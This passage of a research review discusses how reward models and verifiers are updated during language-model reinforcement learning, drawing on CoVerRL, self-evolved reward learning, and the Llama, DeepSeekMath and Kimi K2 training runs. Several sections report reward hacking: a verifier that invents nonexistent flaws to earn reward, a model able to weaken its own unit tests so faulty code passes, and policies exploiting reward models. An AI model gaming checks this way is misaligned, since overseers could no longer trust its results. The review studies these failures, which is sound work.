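Pan and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. The table shows their results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and one set of science questions.

| Version | First attempt (%) | After self-correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Voting alone (TTRL) | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| CoVerRL | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Without dropping problems the verifier rejects | 34.6 | 36.8 |
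| Without training the verifier | 33.4 | 33.5 |
| Without training on corrections | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| With the usual limit on each update | 34.4 | 34.7 |

Without verifier training, nearly all of the gain disappeared. This comes closer to testing a frozen filter against a retrained one than the experiments with answer keys do, because here the verifier helps decide what the policy trains on. But the frozen verifier had never been trained to verify, so the result shows that training the verifier helped, but not that the training had to continue as the policy changed. Freezing the verifier halfway through the run would test whether continued training matters.

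The last row shows that part of the gain came from CoVerRL allowing larger increases in a token's probability than TTRL does. With the usual limit, CoVerRL's advantage on first attempts shrinks from 3.8 points to 1.3. TTRL can't simply adopt the looser limit, because it collapsed when Pan and colleagues tried that.

Joint training can also fail by making the verifier reject everything. Pan and colleagues combined voting with PAG, an existing method that trains a model to check and revise its own solutions. The verifier stopped accepting correct solutions, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45 per cent almost to zero. They blame an imbalance in the data, in which solutions that agree with the vote look alike while the others are wrong in many different ways. CoVerRL avoids this failure by using equal numbers of the two kinds of solution and a different training algorithm.

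### A reward model that labels its own training data

A small set of human labels can go further if a reward model labels the remaining data itself. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, started with 15 per cent of the human labels in several preference datasets. The method then repeats three steps:

1. The reward model estimates the probability that each answer in an unlabelled pair is good.
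2. It keeps the pairs in which one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. Once too few pairs meet this condition, it keeps pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.3.
3. It trains on the selected pairs, with the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses, this raised the accuracy of a Llama 3 8B reward model from 56.9 to 68.6 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent when the model was trained with all the human labels. Across four datasets and three models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points, and the average final accuracy was within 0.3 points of the average with all the labels.

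The first pass gave the largest gain, 4.5 points on average. The second gave the smallest, and in one case it lowered accuracy. According to the accompanying proof, accuracy should improve or stay stable, but the proof assumes only that confident labels are right more than half the time. If a reward model is already right 70 per cent of the time, labels that are right 60 per cent of the time could easily make it worse.

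These experiments show that a reward model can learn more from a few human labels, but they don't show that it can stay accurate as the policy changes. The answers in the dataset stayed the same, and the policy began training only after the reward model had finished training. Huang, Fan and colleagues suggest that the improved policy could write new answers for the reward model to label, but they didn't test this because of the cost of PPO.

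Self-labelling could be harmful in such a loop. If the filter in the three-class example labelled new solutions and trained on its most confident labels, its bias toward the exploit would grow.

### Newer judgements against new labels

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares self-made labels with true ones under otherwise similar conditions. It uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

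The policy writes several solutions, then judges each of them several times. The loop labels a solution correct if the share of favourable verdicts reaches a threshold, and incorrect if the share of unfavourable verdicts does. It discards the rest and trains with DPO on pairs of solutions labelled correct and incorrect. For comparison, Qi and colleagues used true labels instead in some rounds.

Gemma 3 4B's own labels were poor. Before training, it accepted 26 of 50 correct solutions and 21 of 50 wrong ones in a sample of puzzles. One round of training on its own labels still raised its accuracy by nearly ten points. The next table shows this model's results on puzzles with up to eight people after it trained on puzzles with two or three.

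| Labels used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 31.0 |
| One round, own labels | 40.7 |
| Two rounds, own labels | 43.3 |
| Three rounds, own labels | 44.1 |
| One round, true labels | 46.6 |
| One round with own labels, then one with true labels | 53.2 |

The second round separates the effect of updating a filter from that of giving it new information. Both versions of the round start with the same policy and use its latest solutions. The policy gains 2.6 points with another round of its own judgements and 12.5 points with true labels. The figures for self-made labels come from the best of four thresholds, and the other three all lowered accuracy in the third round.

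Self-made labels mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The policy solved more puzzles on the first attempt, but its chance of finding a solution in 32 attempts hardly changed, which fits the theory of sharpening.

Larger models can do better. Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8 per cent when it also revised its solutions after its own verdicts, close to the 53.6 per cent it reached with true labels. This is the study's strongest result for self-made labels, but the run with true labels had only one round and no revisions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 19.4 per cent with the same self-revision method and 30.6 per cent with true labels, so Gemma's close result may depend on the model as well as its size.

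The gains were smaller with broader training material. Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on 20,000 prompts that included proofs and science questions. Its accuracy rose from 75.8 to 77.4 per cent on MATH and didn't improve on GSM8K. They suspect that the model can't reliably recognise plausible but flawed reasoning, though the change of training material may also have contributed.

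### Whether training both together solves the problem

All these studies measured accuracy against outside labels or rules, but for different lengths of training and with different amounts of outside help.

| Study | What renews the filter | Outside labels used in training | Length of training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | the latest policy's judgement | none | a few rounds; gap near zero after two or three | answer keys, mathematics |
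| Shafayat and colleagues | the latest policy's vote | none | peak at 400–600 steps on DAPO, then collapse | answer keys, mathematics |
| Soft-SVeRL, no safeguards | the latest policy's judgement | none | 400 steps, with collapse | rules for following instructions |
| Soft-SVeRL, with safeguards | verifier training | examples for the verifier | 100 steps | rules for following instructions |
| CoVerRL | verifier training on votes | none | two passes over MATH | answer keys, mathematics and science |
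| Self-Evolved Reward Learning | the reward model's confident labels | 15 per cent of the human labels | about three passes, before policy training | human preferences |
| Qi and colleagues, own labels | the latest policy's judgement | none | up to three rounds | exact solutions to logic puzzles |

CoVerRL provides the best evidence that joint training can help without outside labels, because its results held for three models and its verifier improved during training. But it trained for only two passes over the 7,500 MATH training problems, or about 230 updates. In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, training with voting alone collapsed only after more than two passes over MATH. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups differ in model and batch size, but CoVerRL's runs may be too short to show whether the method prevents such a collapse or only delays it.

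CoVerRL renews its verifier with information from comparing 32 of the policy's own solutions. This can expose errors that the policy makes only some of the time, but not an error that appears in both every solution and the verifier's check, like the sign error in the problem of the two lines. Later rounds depend on these comparisons even as training makes the solutions more alike.

Developers without an answer key could watch for a collapse by labelling a small sample of outputs. With 100 labelled prompts at each checkpoint, a fall from 74 to 55 per cent, as in Soft-SVeRL's collapse, would probably show. A 3-point gain, like the stabilised version's, would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

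## What developers report about updating reward models in large training runs

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so developers often must rely on a learned filter. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published accounts of large training runs in which they kept updating a reward model or verifier as the policy improved. These accounts show what is practical at scale and which failures the developers noticed, but they rarely isolate the effect of the updates.

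### Fresh human comparisons before each round

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open language models, covers five successive versions of a chat model. Each version came out of roughly the same cycle:

1. Annotators write prompts and choose between two responses to each, which come from two variants of the model. They also rate how much better the chosen response is.
2. Meta trains new reward models on the enlarged set of comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety.
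3. The latest policy, with 70 billion parameters, writes several answers to each prompt, and the best reward model available picks one.
4. Fine-tuning on the selected answers produces the next version. Late in the project, Meta added PPO after this step.

Meta collected annotators' comparisons in weekly batches. It explains that each improvement to the policy changed the kind of response it wrote and, citing earlier research, that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those it was trained on. Before each new round of tuning, Meta therefore collected comparisons of responses from the latest versions of the policy.

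Meta also held out 1,000 examples from every batch to test its reward models. On the helpfulness examples, the final helpfulness model agreed with the annotators 63.2 per cent of the time. Agreement was 80.7 per cent when the annotators considered one response significantly better, but 54.7 per cent when they saw little or no difference. A lower score on the newest batch therefore doesn't prove that a reward model is out of date, because the responses in that batch may be closer in quality. Testing the old and retrained reward models on the same batch would distinguish the two explanations.

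Accuracy rose as weekly batches accumulated and had not levelled off by the end. But each batch made the training set both larger and more recent, so this trend can't show how much the newer responses helped.

Besides the reward model, Meta had to adjust the sampling temperature during training because the best value changed, much as it did in B-STaR. For one of the later policies, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when Meta drew 10 to 100 samples per prompt.

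Meta used a similar cycle for Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new human comparisons. The policy generated 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected the best. Meta then trained the policy on those responses, followed by DPO. Annotators could now edit the response they preferred, which gave the reward model three ranked responses to train on instead of two. Meta also made the prompts more complex as the policy improved, so the reward model trained on harder prompts as well as newer responses.

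### Labels from answer keys and other checkable tasks

DeepSeek updated a reward model without annotators. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO and used it to train a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek's reason for updating was similar to Meta's: the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. After a set number of training steps, DeepSeek used the policy's latest solutions as new training data for the reward model, labeling them by whether the answers were right, and then continued training the policy with the updated reward model.

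With an answer key, labelling new solutions takes only computing time. The reward model can still be useful because it gives graded scores, and in DeepSeek's experiments a version that scored every step did better than one that scored only whole solutions. But flawed solutions that match the answer key are labelled correct, as they are in the training data for V-STaR's verifier.

Moonshot AI reports that its Kimi K2 model acts as its own critic on tasks with no answer key, such as creative writing. The model compares its responses in pairs and ranks them using rubrics. Moonshot first trained the critic on human preference data, then kept updating it during reinforcement learning with the policy's latest attempts at tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming.

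This gives the critic outside information, which the self-judging policy that collapsed in Soft-SVeRL lacked. However, the new labels don't come from the tasks that the critic has to judge without them. Getting better at spotting wrong calculations may not help it spot a dull story. Moonshot expects the improvement to transfer, but the gain from self-judgement in Song and colleagues' experiments varied greatly between tasks. Collecting human comparisons of creative writing at several points in training would test the transfer directly.

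### Labels from repeated checking

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language have no final answer to check against a reference, and experts take a long time to mark them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with expert marks and gradually replaced them with automatic labels. Their verifier reads a proof, lists any problems, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They train the policy to write proofs that score highly.

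The verifier's first training data came from 17,503 competition problems. An existing DeepSeek model wrote and revised proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier earned a reward of

1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that it followed the required format. This reward had a loophole. The verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing a problem that wasn't there.

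To close the loophole, experts also marked the verifier's analyses. Shao and colleagues used these marks to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier reported were real and justified its score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

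As the policy improved, its proofs contained subtler errors that the verifier could miss in a single reading. Shao and colleagues labelled these new proofs as follows:

1. The verifier analyses the proof several times independently.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier assesses it several times, and the majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, it gets a score of 1.
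4. The remaining proofs go to human experts or are left out.

Analysing a proof repeatedly helps because only one analysis has to find a flaw. If each analysis has a 20 per cent chance of finding a certain error, 16 independent analyses will all miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. False alarms also add up. If each analysis has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a problem in a sound proof, at least one of 16 will do so 81 per cent of the time. The meta-verifier therefore has to remove most of these false alarms, which is easier than finding errors from scratch.

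The analyses all come from the same model, though, so they can all miss the same error, as CoVerRL's checks can. When they do, a flawed proof enters the training data with a score of 1, and retraining on that label would reinforce the mistake.

In the last two iterations, automatic labels replaced the experts. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement when checked, but they don't say how often the two disagreed or on what kinds of proof. A small set of expert marks from each iteration would show whether a shared blind spot was growing.

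### What to keep from earlier rounds

For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on the preference comparisons from all rounds so far, leaving out those with responses too similar to be informative. For DPO, which updates the policy directly, Meta used mainly the latest batches so that the examples would resemble the current policy's outputs.

Simulations by Wolf and colleagues support keeping all the comparisons, since pooling worked best in them. For Llama 2, Meta even kept public comparisons of other models' responses, of which about 1.5 million were available. It had first used them only because its own data wasn't ready. It saw no harm from keeping them, and thought they might help the reward model generalise and make it harder to exploit.

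When DeepSeek updated the reward model in *DeepSeekMath*, it mixed in 10 per cent of old data. It continued training from the old reward model's weights, which already reflected the earlier examples, so it needed the old data mainly to prevent forgetting. Each update takes less compute this way than training on everything again, but DeepSeek doesn't compare 10 per cent with other percentages.

The policy can also lose abilities as it is updated. Up to the third version of Llama 2's chat model, Meta chose training answers only from the previous version's samples. The third version was worse than earlier ones at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions. It reports that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

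The regression happened even though Meta was updating its reward models. If the latest policy rarely writes a good rhyme, even a better reward model has few good rhymes to select. A training loop may therefore need to keep old solutions for the policy as well as old labels for the filter.

### Faults that developers fixed outside the reward model

In the early rounds of Llama 3, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its training data. The reward model had selected much of this data, so it had not reliably excluded these habits. Meta wrote rules to remove or change the affected examples and limited the share containing phrases such as "I'm sorry". Developers can apply rules like these immediately, without waiting for enough new comparisons to retrain the reward model.

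A different filter was too strict. Earlier versions of Llama 3 judged responses that contained code, giving one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only those with both points. Benchmark results fell at first, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of responses to difficult prompts. Meta then revised some of the responses to the hardest prompts until they passed. Measuring acceptance rates separately for easy and hard prompts would reveal this problem, which the overall rate can hide.

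Meta also found that training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own programming solutions didn't help and could make it worse, so it added checks that ran the code. The model wrote unit tests for its solutions, and if a solution failed, the model could change either the code or the tests. About 20 per cent of the solutions were wrong at first but later corrected. Letting the model change the tests means it can fix faulty ones, but it can also weaken a sound test so that a bad program passes. Hidden tests would show how often this happened.

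For Kimi K2, Moonshot tried to prevent exploits with rules in the critic's rubrics. Responses mustn't begin by praising the user or the question, and they mustn't explain why they are good. Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident answers even when the question is ambiguous, partly because they discourage disclaimers. Updating the critic on mathematics problems doesn't remove this bias, because the rubrics stay the same.

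*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a controlled study that supports adding penalties for specific exploits. The study trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. Its method, Dynalize, searches the policy's responses for new exploits during training and adds penalties for them. With Dynalize, the policy could train for longer and reached higher quality than with the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the exploits the researchers had found did not prevent further exploitation. The model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent, so the failure could not be seen from test accuracy.

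Dynalize can act only after an exploit starts to appear, and each experiment used a single, fairly uniform task. Still, the result shows that retraining isn't always enough, even when the new data contain the exploit.

### Evidence that the updates helped

Meta checked Llama 2 for overoptimisation by comparing its reward models with a more general one trained on varied public data. It found no sign of divergence and suspected that regularly updating its reward models had helped to prevent it. This is encouraging, but Meta's own reward models had also learned from public comparisons, so they could share some errors with the general one. Meta doesn't describe a parallel run that kept an early reward model in place, which could have tested whether the updates helped.

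Outside judges also gave a less favourable picture than the reward models. Meta's reward models rated the Llama 2 chat model above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety from the third version onwards. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2's advantage was smaller, though the latest version still had a win rate above 60 per cent. Human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36 per cent of comparisons and called 31.5 per cent ties, which leaves 32.5 per cent for ChatGPT. The human comparisons used different prompts, so the size of the gap between human and model judgments isn't reliable. Meta thought its reward models might favour its own chat model and checked major versions with human raters.

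*DeepSeekMath* reports a large improvement from two rounds of updates, most of it in the first. But at each update, DeepSeek also reset the drift penalty to measure distance from the current policy, which let the policy move further. Ackermann and colleagues obtained much of their improvement from a similar change to the penalty alone. DeepSeek's result therefore supports its whole procedure but doesn't show how much the new reward model contributed.

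A separate experiment in *DeepSeekMath* shows more clearly that recent samples matter for the policy's own training. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on solutions filtered by their final answers, comparing solutions from the initial policy with solutions from the current one. The results were similar early in training, but the model trained on current solutions was clearly ahead later. The filter used the same rule throughout, so updating a reward model can't explain this gain.

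The best evidence for DeepSeekMath-V2 comes from mathematicians who marked its finished proofs. They judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The final training iterations, which used automatic labels, evidently didn't ruin the policy. But the system reached these scores with extensive search, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, and Shao and colleagues don't report how a policy trained only with the first verifier would have done.

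### Schedules and costs

The five training runs differ more in where their labels came from than in how the developers decided when to update.

| Training run | When the update happened | Source of new labels | Use of earlier data or weights | Main cost of updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | before each new version | human comparisons, in weekly batches | earlier and public comparisons kept | about 1.4 million human comparisons |
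| Llama 3 | in each of six rounds | human comparisons and edits | all rounds for the reward model, mainly the latest for DPO | human labelling in every round |
| DeepSeekMath | after a set number of steps | answer checking | old weights, with 10 per cent old data | computing time |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | at the start of each iteration | experts, then repeated automatic checks | weights from the previous iteration | expert marks at first, then many model analyses per proof |
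| Kimi K2 | continuously | checkable tasks | critic first trained on preference data | computing time |

In all five runs, the developers updated the reward model according to the training schedule. None of them describes waiting until its accuracy fell below some limit, so other developers can't learn from these runs how much decline they can tolerate. The runs also don't show whether Meta could have used fewer rounds, or whether Moonshot's continuous updates worked better than occasional ones would have.

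Human comparisons cost more with every round, but they cover tasks that no rule can check. Where answer keys exist, frequent updates are cheap. DeepSeekMath-V2 falls between these cases because experts provided the initial standard and additional computation extended it to new proofs. As a policy improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, so this approach may need more analyses per proof even if the number of proofs doesn't change.

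These figures may not be typical of the industry. The five runs produced open-weight models from Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the most recent run dates from 2025. Companies that don't release their weights may follow different schedules, and the cost of updating may be different for newer models.

DeepSeek chose to avoid the work of updating reward models in a later project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the company's work from GRPO to its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the developers left neural reward models out of their large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning because the policy might exploit them. They also rejected process reward models, partly because steps are hard to define and judge, and partly because such models would be open to exploitation and need a retraining system.
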